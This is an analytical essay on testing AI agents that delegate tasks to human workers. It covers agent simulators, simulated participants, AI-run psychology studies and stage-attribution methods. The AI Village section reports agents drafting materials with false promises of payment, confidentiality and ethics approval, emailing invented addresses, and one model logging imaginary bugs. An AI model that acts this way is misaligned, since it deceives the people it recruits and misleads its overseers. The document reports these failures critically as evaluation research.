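Comparisons of AI-written and expert-written guidance often test it on another AI, as *SkillsBench* did. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o wrote replies to students' mistakes. Some replies used a three-step framework from interviews with expert tutors, and others used guidance that a model had drawn from tutoring conversations. The paper concludes that models can explain what expert tutors do better than the tutors can, but guidance that suits GPT-4o may not suit a person. Work on data labelling has a similar gap. For example, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) studies how well models follow guidelines written by people, not how well people follow guidelines written by models.

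The specification score would supply the missing comparison, with people as the readers. To find the cause of failures as well, a tester could take three further measurements:

- **Missing steps:** someone who already understands the project tries to do the task using only what is in the brief.
- **Misunderstood steps:** workers explain in their own words what they are going to record before they set out.
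- **Unnoticed errors:** workers say how confident they are in each entry, and the tester counts the confident wrong ones.

Asking workers to explain the task may make them read the brief more carefully, so the tester should ask only a random half of them. The tester can also put a deliberate mistake into an otherwise correct brief, such as the wrong street number for a shop, and count how many workers report it instead of photographing the wrong building.

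Helping workers notice errors could help as much as rewriting the steps. Suppose 80% of workers get an entry right the first time. If half the others notice their mistake and correct it on the spot, 90% of entries end up right without the agent paying for a second visit. For the holiday notices, one extra sentence might be enough: "If the sign mentions a date or a holiday, ask someone in the shop for the normal hours."

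## Tests in which the workers are simulated

Experiments with real workers are expensive to repeat. One run of the 200-shop job costs $1,000 in pay, so testing one agent 100 times would cost $100,000, and the workers and their moods would vary between runs. For similar reasons, Blythe, Botello and colleagues built software that imitates office workers, including their fatigue and mistakes (*Testing Cyber Security with Simulated Humans*).

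A tester can also decide in advance how good simulated workers are. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) describes artificial crowds of 100 workers in which 10% could be replaced with adversarial ones. On a real marketplace, the tester never knows exactly how many workers are faking. Simulation also lets testers study unwitting workers without deceiving anyone.

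### Manager Agent Gym

The most complete simulation of this kind is Manager Agent Gym, which Masters and colleagues released in October 2025. It contains 20 office projects, such as a marketing campaign and a banking licence application. Each project is a graph of tasks, some of which cannot start until others have finished. At each step the manager takes an action, and workers then carry out every assigned task that is ready to start.

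The manager can take 16 actions:

| Purpose | Actions |
|---|---|
| Assign work | Give one task to a worker, or all pending tasks to one worker |
| Change the plan | Create, remove, rewrite or split a task; add or remove a dependency |
| Gather information | Check overall progress, list available workers, list pending tasks, inspect a task |
| Communicate | Send a message |
| Other | Wait, ask to end the project, record a failed action |

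The manager can inspect finished work and create a new task to redo it, but it cannot set pay, reject a submission or withhold money for bad work. The simulator therefore tests decomposition and coordination much better than verification.

Some workers are language models with tools, and others are software that simulates people. DeepFlow's *Comprehensive Library Documentation*, from the company that makes the simulator, lists a schedule, skills and an hourly rate as settings for a human worker. The software also adds random noise and limits how much work each simulated person can take on. Workers join and leave partway through, and a simulated client can change priorities, such as from speed to quality.

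The simulator produces five scores: completed deliverables, rule-following, fit with the client's priorities, the manager's communication with the client, and the number of simulated hours the project took. An AI judge decides whether each deliverable is complete. In the marketing campaign, one deliverable earns up to 18 points if a documented framework for tracking the brand is ready for use. Nobody runs the campaign, so a high score mostly means that the right documents exist.

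### Why assigning everything at once did better

Masters and colleagues had GPT-5 manage all 20 projects in three ways, with five random seeds for each project and at most 100 actions per run. One manager reasoned step by step and chose freely among the actions. Another assigned every task to the most suitable worker at the start and then left the team alone. The third took actions picked at random.

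| Manager | Goal completion (0 to 1) | Rule-following (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The simplest plan completed the most work. In projects with many tasks, such as an airline launch or a marketing campaign, it beat step-by-step reasoning by 0.373 in goal completion. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm.

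The step-by-step manager took 46.9 simulated hours on average. Assigning everything at the start was faster in 16 of the 20 projects, and saved 82.9 hours in the marketing campaign. The difference seems to be mainly due to waiting. About three-quarters of the step-by-step manager's counted actions assigned a single task, so some workers had nothing to do until their turn came. Tasks that depended on a human worker's output also couldn't start until that person had finished.

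Planning does not seem to be the problem. Masters and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test with the older GPT-4.1, which split 15 tasks and added 9 dependencies, whereas GPT-5 split 217 and added 234. GPT-4.1 sent more messages and checked on progress more often, but it completed fewer goals. No experiment separated the effect of slow assignment from that of the extra dependencies, so the explanation remains partly a guess.

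In projects with a lot of documentation and auditing, the faster manager, which assigned everything at once, scored 0.419 for following rules, against 0.579 for the one that reasoned step by step. Some delays are worthwhile for an agent that hires people, such as holding back 190 shop visits until a ten-shop pilot is finished. A good manager would start slow human tasks early and do other work in the meantime. The simulated hours can show where a plan gets stuck, but they are a poor forecast of how long real people would take.

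### Planning handovers between workers

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the workers altogether. The model receives a project already divided into tasks. It decides which worker does each task, which results to pass on, and how much of each result to keep when the next worker has limited memory. A fixed set of rules then calculates what would happen. If the plan leaves out a necessary handover, for example, the missing result contributes only half its value to the next task.

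The final score is a simple average:

Score = (Q + E_time + E_token) / 3

Q is the quality of the final results, E_time compares the project's duration with the shortest possible one, and E_token compares the text the models process with what a single worker would need. The best scores fell steadily as the projects grew:

| Tasks in the project | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | GPT-5.5 | 0.810 |
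| 20 | GLM-5.1 | 0.746 |
| 50 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.644 |
| 100 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.573 |

Missing handovers explained most of the difference between strong and weak planners. In projects with 100 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro left out 0.07 handovers on average, while the much smaller Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini left out 22.7. When Ren and colleagues filled in the missing handovers automatically, the gap in quality between the two models fell from 0.247 to 0.035. Raising the limit on team size from 16 workers to 64 more than doubled the number of workers the models used but barely changed the scores.

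In the shop example, an agent would forget a handover if it sent a third worker to settle a disagreement about the bakery without mentioning what the first two reported. *OrchBench* can catch such mistakes cheaply, but the division into tasks is fixed and workers never do a task badly, so it measures only part of decomposition.

Ren and colleagues also checked their simulation against real runs with AI workers. Across six models, the simulated scores correlated at 0.816 with the quality of real results, but six models are very few, and without Doubao the correlation falls to 0.421. In a more convincing test, they used the simulator to pick one missing handover to add to each of 20 plans, where adding one helped. The average score in real runs rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5.

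### Waiting for slow results

An agent that hires people will have to deal with results that arrive late or twice. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 200 tasks with AI workers. Software holds back each result until the main agent reaches a chosen point in its work. In one task, an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement. In another, a worker refuses to handle part of a set of restaurant deliveries.

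Each response gets a score out of 100:

Score = 100 × (P + R) / 2

P is the share of process requirements, such as making the needed changes and checking the result, that the agent met. R is how well the outcome met its requirements. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept its original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It met two of three process requirements and every outcome requirement, so it scored 83.3.

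Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average of the nine models, at 45.1, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 39.7, while Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, at 19.2. Recovery programs written for each event scored between 96 and 99, so the tasks were feasible. The models did worst with duplicate reports (8.6 on average) and failed workers (12.2). An agent with the same weakness might pay twice for one shop visit or, when one worker drops out, order new visits to shops it already has reports for. But an agent also scores zero if it ends the task before the late result arrives, so a low average can reflect stopping too early as well as handling the result badly.

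All nine models also completed fewer tasks when results arrived one at a time than when they arrived together, averaging 26.0% against 29.7%. Telling three of the models to rebuild their plan after every result raised their response scores by only about three points. An agent could avoid the problem by waiting for all the results, but if it had asked people to make 200 visits, it would have to wait for the slowest one. Runs in *Async-RBench* last at most 40 minutes, whereas a person might take hours or days to reply.

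### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Language models can also play the people in a test, and researchers have compared them with real participants. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, reran 12 classic psychology and economics experiments with ten models as the participants. They first measured whether the simulated and human data supported the same conclusion:

A = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

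Here π_h is the probability that an effect exists according to the human data, and π_a is the same probability according to the simulated data. If π_h is 0.95 and π_a is 0.20, agreement is 0.23. An adjustment penalises effects that go in the wrong direction.

The best average agreement was 0.53. On a separate score for reproducing effect sizes, the best result was 0.265, compared with about 0.93 for a perfect human replication. The correlation between effect sizes in people and in models never exceeded 0.31, so the strongest effects in people were often not the strongest in the simulation. This is a serious problem for a tester who wants to know whether higher pay or a clearer brief would improve the work more.

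Giving the models an age, occupation and other personal details raised agreement for nine of the ten, but adding a life story did not reliably raise it further. Mixing the models together lowered agreement. The experiments were classic studies of judgement, games and social behaviour, so the results may not carry over to a paid job.

Conversations with customer-service agents are closer to hired work. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people from Prolific with 31 AI models at playing the customers in 165 tasks. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 for resembling real people, whereas different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They volunteered complete information early and seldom complained about the agent's mistakes. This made the tasks easier,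 so the agents succeeded more often than they did with real people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, so a tester cannot correct the error by subtracting a fixed number of points. Changing the model that played the customer also changed the success rate by up to nine percentage points.

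### What the simulated workers leave out

Real workers misread instructions, cheat, ask questions, go silent and get suspicious. The simulations contain only some of this behaviour. *OrchBench* has none of it, because it never runs a worker. The other two compare as follows:

| Behaviour | Manager Agent Gym | Async-RBench |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the task | AI workers can do so; simulated people have random noise | AI workers can do so |
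| Cheating to save effort | No setting for it | Not one of the eight scenarios |
| Asking questions | Workers can send messages | Not one of the eight scenarios |
| Going silent | Workers leave at scheduled times | Late results and failed workers |
| Getting suspicious | No setting for it | Not one of the eight scenarios |

Random noise is a poor substitute for simulated workers misreading the brief. A clearer brief will not reduce random errors, but it could prevent misreadings such as every worker copying the same holiday notice.

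Leaving cheating out of the simulation matters even more. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a labelling job on Mechanical Turk that was open only to workers with an approval rate of at least 97%. The researchers still rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions (49.2%), mainly because the explanations were meaningless or obviously copied. Approved work took about three minutes on average, and the published averages imply that rejected work took about one minute and 40 seconds. If simulated workers never rush or cheat, an agent has little reason to check their work, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would detect shirking.

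Suspicion is the hardest behaviour to add to a simulated worker. If the worker accepts every task, the test cannot show which tasks real people would refuse, and a model told to be wary may refuse for reasons that would not occur to a person.

### Fitting simulated workers to real submissions

A more realistic simulation would learn from work that people have submitted. *CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for labels, votes and product ratings. A language model gives a standard answer to each question, and a smaller model adds each simulated participant's personal bias. The paper reports promising matches with human data. But its simulated participants make simple decisions, such as choosing a label, whereas a shop worker can also send a fake photo or ask what the agent meant.

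A tester could build such a model for the shop job by hiring real people for several hundred visits and randomly varying the pay, the amount of checking and the clarity of the brief. The tester would record whether each change makes workers more or less likely to fake work, misread the brief, ask questions or drop out. The tester should then use the model to predict the results of new jobs, with briefs written by requesters who were not in the original data. If those predictions fail, the simulation cannot fairly compare agents that write in different ways.

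If they succeed, the tester could rerun the job thousands of times to find out how an agent copes when the share of fakes rises from 2% to 50%, or whether a new model checks work better than the old one. The tester could also use the simulation to select the most promising agents for an expensive test with real workers.

Running a simulation more often does not make its assumptions more accurate. Suppose a simulation bases its share of bad submissions on a sample of 200 real ones, of which 40 are bad. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 26%. If an agent detects 80% of bad submissions and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, between 3.5% and 7% of the submissions it accepts would be bad. Sampling more real submissions would narrow that range.

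The simulation is also reliable only for situations like those in the data. If an agent finds a new way to explain the job, or workers invent a new way to fake a visit, the fitted model has no data from which to predict the result. An agent that fails with unusually cooperative simulated workers might still succeed with real ones. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulations can underestimate success on hard tasks, and a resourceful person may complete a job from a brief that a simulated worker could not follow. A developer who wants to argue that a model cannot get a task done through hired people would therefore still need to test it with some real people.

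## AI systems that ran studies on recruited participants

Psychologists often pay strangers to take part in short online studies, and several AI systems have now run such studies themselves. These studies are a clean test of delegation with real people. A platform such as Prolific recruits and pays the participants and reports when they have finished, but the requester still has to decide what to ask, write a task that strangers can follow, judge which answers are usable and combine them into a finding.

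In the 200-shop job, a tester can visit a bakery to check its hours, but nobody can directly check whether a study participant really trusts a recommendation. The requester can only judge whether participants took the task seriously, for example by including questions with known answers or checking that their responses are consistent. A flaw in the study's design spoils every answer, and rejecting careless participants does not fix it.

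### The AI Village experiment

The AI Village is a public project in which AI agents pursue goals together in a group chat, each with its own computer and internet access. In 2025 the organisers gave six models 30 hours over two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on people. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Tekofsky reported in *Research Robots* that they recruited 39 people but accidentally left out the experimental condition.

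The agents planned an experiment on what makes people trust an AI's recommendations. It would vary three features, giving 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conditions, and use five scenarios, giving 90 versions in all. These details come from the timeline in AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, which an AI model summarised and which may contain errors. Claude Opus calculated that they needed 126 participants, seven per condition. Claude Sonnet added rooms and time slots for in-person sessions, although the agents had no venue and no money to pay anyone.

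Claude Opus then wrote the survey, which asked for the last digit of the participant's birth year. The agents meant to use this digit to assign people to conditions, but they never built the part that did the assigning. The digit would have worked badly anyway, because its ten possible values are too few for 18 conditions. Most respondents were also between 25 and 34, a range in which the last digit of a birth year reveals a person's age, so the agents could have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of the AI's behaviour.

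This was mainly a failure of specification, because the plan included conditions and the survey left them out. The agents held a trial run that should have exposed the omission, but the three respondents were Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Claude Opus tried to calculate statistics from their responses and concluded that the sample was biased, since everyone in it was young and preferred not to state a gender. It did not try the planned comparison, which would have shown that the data did not record a condition for anyone. It discovered this only on the last day, when it exported the real responses. A tester can therefore check whether an agent tries its final analysis on trial data before it recruits anyone.

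The agents also wrote promises they could not keep. GPT-5 drafted a separate survey that falsely promised payment and referred to an ethics review board that did not exist, though it never showed the draft to the other agents or to any participant. Other materials promised confidentiality, which was impossible because everything in the AI Village is public. The specification score described earlier would not detect this problem, because people can follow instructions correctly while believing a false promise. A tester should separately count the statements in a brief that the requester cannot honor.

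The organisers sent three messages to stop the agents from misleading participants. In them, the organisers asked for a design without payment, confidentiality or ethics approval, and reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers. According to AI Digest, an organiser also told the agents to stop listing software bugs and start the experiment, and later paid for a survey account that could hold more than ten responses. The 39 responses therefore depended partly on human management. Tekofsky notes that the recruitment methods the organisers suggested were the most effective.

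Recruitment went badly for reasons that had little to do with delegation. Websites blocked the agents with tests designed to keep out bots, some of the agents' social media accounts were suspended, and most of the email addresses that Claude Sonnet wrote to were made up. A funded account on Prolific would have avoided most of these problems, but it would not have supplied the missing experimental conditions, so neither 39 nor 126 responses could have supported the planned comparison.

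### From an idea to a finished paper

Around the same time, the company Explore Science took a much more structured approach. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, first posted in August 2025) describes a system in which a master agent hands each stage of a study to another agent. Those agents can call on specialists that write code, search the literature, look for faults or review the work. More than 50 agents contributed to the studies, running on publicly available models that included Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1.

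The system produced three psychology papers. In the first study, participants did a task that measured how precisely they remembered what they saw, rotated shapes in their minds in a second task, and filled in a questionnaire about how vivid their mental images were. The system found no correlation between performance on the two tasks. In the other two studies, it used the same data to test new questions, such as whether people with vivid mental images are more influenced by what they saw a moment earlier, and also found little or no relationship.

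The first study recruited 288 people on Prolific, the sample size the system had calculated. The system calculated that the second and third studies needed 120 and 566 people, but both reused the first study's data, so the third had about half the planned number of participants.

Much of the delegation was done before the system started:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the two tasks and the questionnaire | People |
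| Building the web page, with instructions and a consent form | People |
| Choosing the research question and sample size | AI |
| Setting age and vision requirements and drafting the Prolific listing | AI |
| Checking the draft and launching it | People |
| Monitoring messages from participants | Two experimenters |
| Screening and analysing the data, and writing the paper | AI |
| Choosing the final versions of some figures | People |

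Wehr and colleagues say the system could have launched the study with a single command, but they added a manual check for oversight and ethical compliance. This is plausible, since later systems launched their own studies. But someone else had already written the task, which is the hardest part of specification. Preparing the Prolific listing took the system about 30 seconds and $0.08 in AI use, while analysing the data took eight and a half hours and $53. A whole study cost about $114 in AI use, and paying participants cost about $4,500.

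The system did more of the verification. One participant produced no data and ten did not finish, which left 277. The system's agents then looked up how other researchers clean such data, compared their exclusion rules with the plan they had registered in advance, and removed unreliable participants and unreliable individual answers. In the first study the system also checked whether people's scores on one half of the trials matched their scores on the other half. This is useful when there are no right answers, because someone who clicks at random will rarely be consistent.

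Scientists who reviewed the three papers praised the data screening and the statistics but found mistakes in how the system combined and reported the results. A table in the first paper showed a significant relationship between errors on the memory task and the vividness of people's mental images, but the paper never discussed it. The second paper gave different numbers of participants in different sections and treated two perfectly correlated measurements as independent. The third did not make clear whether a threshold was 70%, as planned, or 65%, as applied. The reviewers also found that the system had made claims the data did not support and misrepresented some theories.

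Some of these errors may have begun early. Wehr and colleagues found that a mistake in the research question or the method tended to survive several rounds of checking, because later agents built on it instead of questioning it. An agent that misunderstands "opening hours" at the start could therefore waste its whole budget.

### Two systems that launched their own studies

Two systems from June 2026 went further and repeated the cycle of designing a study, recruiting people and learning from the results. Both used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

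The first system, described in *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), was built at Stanford and studied which sequences of coin flips look random to people. The researchers started it with four theories from earlier research. In each round, its agents proposed 100 to 300 pairs of sequences and kept about 32. They put the study online, recruited 40 people on Prolific and used the answers to revise the theories. The researchers ran three separate series of three rounds, with 360 places for participants in total. Each round of data collection took 25 to 48 minutes.

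To choose the pairs, the system calculated how much each was likely to reveal:

EIG(c) = H(M) − Σ P(r | c) H(M | r, c)

EIG is the expected information gain, H(M) is the uncertainty about which theory is right, c is a pair of sequences and r is a participant's answer. The sum is the average uncertainty that would remain after one answer. Suppose two theories are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If one predicts that 90% of people will pick the left sequence and the other predicts 10%, an answer leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty on average, a gain of 0.53 bits. If both predict 70%, the answer cannot distinguish them and the gain is zero. By the same reasoning, an agent would spend its money on shops where its sources disagree.

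The second system, AutoCog, studied how people choose between two products when several experts have rated each one and some experts are more accurate than others. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that each defend a theory and design an experiment that should favour it. AutoRA, a software package for automating research, put the experiments online and recruited 25 people for each. Each run had five cycles of two experiments, for a total of 250 participants. The researchers did two runs, one with yes-or-no ratings and one with ratings on a scale.

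Before paying anyone to take part in an experiment, AutoCog simulated participants who followed each theory. It accepted the experiment only if the planned measurement would clearly separate the theories with 25 people. This kind of simulation would probably have caught the missing conditions in the AI Village. However, if every attempt failed the test, AutoCog ran the last one anyway.

Both systems improved on the theories they started with. AUTO-PSYCH found a better-fitting theory in all three series, although in the third the new theory only slightly outperformed one of the originals. AutoCog's second run led to the theory that a higher rating matters less when the ratings are already high, so going from 0 to 1 sways people more than going from 4 to 5. Jagadish and colleagues then tested this theory in a separate study they designed themselves, with 150 new participants. Its predictions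 matched people's choices more often than those of three older theories, and 58% of people preferred the option with the advantage at the low end. A third prediction received only weak support. The new study is better evidence than a good fit to the original data, because AutoCog could not have adjusted its theory to answers it had not seen.

### What the templates supplied

In both systems, researchers wrote almost everything that participants read. The prompt for AUTO-PSYCH's implementation agent requires every experiment to be identical except for the coin sequences. The agent must copy the instructions, the question and the closing message word for word, and other software adds the consent form. A checking program rejects pages that break the rules. Participants saw the question "Which sequence looks more random?" above two sequences and two buttons, and only the sequences came from the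 AI.

One edit to the prompt is labelled as a way to stop models from adding a second consent form, so with less control the agents had probably been writing their own. The prompt also included two conflicting versions of the template, because the researchers had merged their files incorrectly. Only one version randomised which side of the screen each sequence appeared on. Prystawski and colleagues checked the code and found that the agent had always used the randomised version, so in this case the AI coped well with a faulty brief from people.

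AutoCog had somewhat more freedom. The researchers set the story about products and experts, the instructions, the two-way choice and the maximum number of trials. The AI chose the number of experts, how accurate each one was, the rating scale, the ratings of each product and how to measure the result. Because the researchers wrote the instructions, a participant who misunderstood the task would have misunderstood their wording, not the AI's.

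The two systems also did little to judge individual participants. AUTO-PSYCH accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 98% in past studies, but a similar filter let through a lot of bad work in the labelling job described earlier. AutoCog ignored key presses during the first second and a half of each trial, which prevents instant clicking but not careless answers after that. It then accounted for carelessness in the data by allowing up to half of a person's answers to be random under each theory.

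That approach can work when careless answers are random. In simulations, Jagadish and colleagues replaced some answers with coin flips and had another AI model rate, from 0 to 1, how closely AutoCog's theories matched the true one. The average rating was 0.70 without coin flips, 0.60 with half the answers replaced, and 0.53 with three-quarters replaced. The approach would work less well if many people made the same mistake, such as reading the experts' accuracy figures the wrong way round, because a shared mistake can look like a discovery about human psychology.

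The table compares the four systems at each stage. "People" means the researchers or organisers.

| Stage | AI Village | Explore Science | AUTO-PSYCH | AutoCog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition: deciding what to ask whom | AI, after people redirected it | AI chose the questions, people chose the tasks | AI chose the coin sequences, people chose the task | AI chose the ratings and experts, people chose the task |
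| Specification: writing the task | AI, without the conditions | People | People, with AI copying their wording | People |
| Recruitment | AI, unpaid, with help from people | AI drafted, people launched | AI, through Prolific | Software, through Prolific |
| Verification: judging the answers | AI noticed the missing conditions too late | AI screened people and answers | Approval filter | Short delay, with careless answers treated as noise |
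| Integration: combining the answers | Planned comparison impossible | AI, with reporting errors | AI, with fixed software to compare theories | AI, with fixed software to compare theories |
| Places filled | 39 | 288 | 360 | 500 |

None of the four fully tests delegation. Only the AI Village agents wrote their own task, but they were also the only ones without money. None of the other three systems had to negotiate with participants or decide how to respond to a complaint. The papers on AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog do not describe the AI as setting the pay ($1 for about three and a half minutes in one and $0.80 for six to eight minutes in the other), so they provide no evidence about whether an AI can balance pay against checking.

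### Scaffolding, templates and models

The software around a model is often called scaffolding. A template goes further and does part of the work in advance. Nobody has given the same model the same study with and without each of these, so the percentage of the difference that comes from each is unknown, though some comparisons narrow it down.

Explore Science's system finished its studies and the AI Village agents did not, probably because people gave Explore Science's system a working experiment, a funded recruitment account and software designed for research. The AI Village agents had to find or build all of these. Better models cannot explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in both projects, and Explore Science otherwise used models such as o1 and Grok-3, while the AI Village had their successors, o3 and Grok 4.

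Wehr and colleagues tested the scaffolding by removing the reviewing agents from one stage at a time and rerunning a study three times for each stage. When the method, the analysis or the writing had no reviewers, one of the three runs failed completely. Without reviewers in the analysis, the system also kept far less data, which suggests that unreviewed screening may discard good answers. Three runs per stage are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the individual models could not reliably do this work unchecked.

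A different general-purpose scaffold might not have helped the AI Village. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes a later test in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 worked in different scaffolds for four months. The organisers noticed no major difference, though this was an impression rather than a measurement, and the test used a newer model. Binksmith expects software built for one kind of task to do much better, but warns that it then becomes hard to tell how much of the problem the programmer solved. The same difficulty applies to AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog.

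The model does make a difference within a given scaffold. The six agents in the AI Village had practically the same tools, but the two Claude models did nearly all the useful work, while o3 spent most of its time recording imaginary software bugs and Grok 4 gave up and played a game. However, the agents shared one project, so an agent may have contributed little partly because another had already taken over its job. For example, Claude Opus took on the materials that Grok 4 was supposed to plan.

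AutoCog provides the best evidence of what a model adds once the template is fixed. Jagadish and colleagues replaced the AI's experiments with randomly generated ones and tested whether the system could still identify the rule behind simulated answers:

| Rule behind the simulated answers | Found with AI-designed experiments | Found with random experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most accurate expert who prefers one product | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
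| Follow the least accurate expert who prefers one product | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Repeat the previous answer | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The AI's designs made no difference for the familiar rule but helped with the strange ones. But some of the benefit may come from the rehearsal, because the random experiments did not have to pass it.

The comparisons suggest that the later systems succeeded at specification and recruitment mostly because of templates, while the models contributed more to choosing informative questions and analysing the answers. The studies are therefore weak evidence that an AI can brief strangers, even though hundreds of strangers completed the tasks. The AI Village is also weak evidence that an AI cannot brief strangers, because its models are now more than a year old and had no budget.

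A fairer test would give a current model a research question, a Prolific account and $500, but no survey. A second copy would get the same question and money plus a template written by experts. Human researchers would also work under both conditions. If the AI matched the humans when both had the template but did much worse than them without it, its weakness would be writing the task. Tekofsky says students often make similar mistakes in their first experiments, so the human researchers should include beginners as well as experts.

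## Finding the stage that failed by replacing it

AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog used researchers' templates instead of instructions written by the AI. A tester can make a similar replacement to find out why an agent fails. If the agent's tables are usually wrong but are right when an expert writes the instructions, the agent's instructions were probably the problem.

The stage scores described earlier measure how well an agent performs each stage, but not how much each weakness harms the final result. Suppose the finished table lists a bakery as open from 10 to 2, when its normal hours are 8 to 6. The worker went in Christmas week and copied a holiday notice. The agent failed at specification because it didn't ask for regular hours in the brief, and at verification because it accepted the report although the photo showed dates on the notice. Its plan also included no phone calls to shops with unusual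 hours, and when a second worker reported the right hours, the agent kept the wrong ones. Correcting any one of these mistakes might have prevented the error, so it has no single cause.

### Two kinds of replacement

**Oracle substitution** means replacing one stage of an AI's work with an expert's to see how much the final result improves. (In computer science, an "oracle" is a source of right answers.) **Ablation** means removing or degrading one stage to see how much the final result worsens.

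For oracle substitution, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the goal, the budget, the pool of workers and the definition of success before the first run.
2. Assign runs at random to two groups, or "arms". In one arm the AI does everything. In the other an expert does one stage.
3. In the expert arm, pause the agent at the chosen stage and give the expert only what the agent had at that point. The expert returns the same kind of output, such as a brief for each task on the agent's list.
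4. Let the agent carry on without telling it who did the work.
5. Have someone who does not know the arm score the final tables, and compare the success rates.

Ablation follows the same steps but uses a crude rule instead of the expert. To remove decomposition, the tester posts the whole goal as one job. Without specification, workers see only a task's title. Without verification, the agent accepts everything. Without integration, software pastes accepted reports into the table in order of arrival. To degrade a stage rather than remove it, the tester might delete one requirement from the brief or reverse a random tenth of the agent's accept-or-reject decisions.

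The two methods answer different questions, so it helps to run both:

| An expert improves the result | Removing the stage harms the result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent does this stage badly, and it matters |
| No | Yes | The agent already does this stage well |
| Yes | Yes | The agent's work helps but could be better |
| No | No | The stage matters little here, or a problem elsewhere hides its effect |

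Removing a stage can do less harm than degrading it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes research on about 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. Removal can even help. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested a small AI agent with five parts switched on or off in all 32 combinations. On 100 maths questions, the agent got 43% right with tools, reasoning and reflection, but only 24% when it also had memory and planning.

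### A worked example

Suppose a tester replaces the agent's instructions, its verification, or both:

| Who writes the instructions | Who verifies the work | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 30% |
| Expert | AI | 55% |
| AI | Expert | 40% |
| Expert | Expert | 80% |

Expert instructions alone add 25 points and expert verification alone adds 10, but together they add 50, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate gains. This is possibly because a second attempt rarely helps if the brief caused the error, as with the holiday notices. With a clear brief, the second report is usually right, so rejecting the first one helps more.

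To divide the 50 points between the two stages, the tester can bring in the experts one at a time and credit each with the improvement that follows. The credit depends on who comes first:

| Order | Credit to instructions | Credit to verification |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions first | 25 | 25 |
| Verification first | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 32.5 | 17.5 |

The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. For any number of stages n, the credit to stage i is

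φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ].

S is a set of stages that experts have taken over, |S| is the number of stages in it, and v(S) is the success rate when experts handle those stages. The sum covers every set S that leaves out stage i, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which the stages before i are exactly those in S.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied this formula to AI agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a weak model in all four and tried a stronger one in every combination of modules. With the weak model throughout, the agent solved 21.6% of 250 algebra problems. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only the planning module, it solved 18.4%, eight fewer problems, which may be chance. Using Claude for both planning and action raised the figure to 63.2%, and adding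 reasoning raised it to 78%. A tester who had replaced only the planning module would have concluded that better planning didn't help.

### What the average hides

In the worked example, expert verification adds 10 points if the agent keeps its own instructions and 25 if an expert writes them. The average, 17.5, applies in neither case. A developer who can improve only one stage needs to know the gain from improving each stage alone, and one who has already improved the instructions needs the 25-point figure.

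Very different agents can also have the same Shapley values. Suppose another agent also goes from 30% to 80% with both experts, but succeeds in 45% of runs with expert instructions alone and 30% with expert verification alone. Its Shapley values are again 32.5 and 17.5 points, but hiring only an expert checker would not raise its success rate. If either expert alone were enough to reach 80%, each stage would get 25 points, and a reader might wrongly think that both needed fixing. A tester should therefore publish the success rate of every arm alongside the Shapley values.

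The credits also depend on the baseline the tester starts with. When Yang and colleagues repeated a robot-control test with a different weak model, 92% of the pairwise rankings of the stronger models' reasoning stayed the same. Only 58% of the rankings of their reflection did, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Likewise, credits measured with one agent and one expert may not apply to another pair.

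### How many runs it takes

To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which means an 80% chance of reaching that threshold if the true rates are p₁ and p₂. For 30% against 55%, the formula gives 58 runs per arm. Smaller effects take far more, as the cost of the 200-shop job shows:

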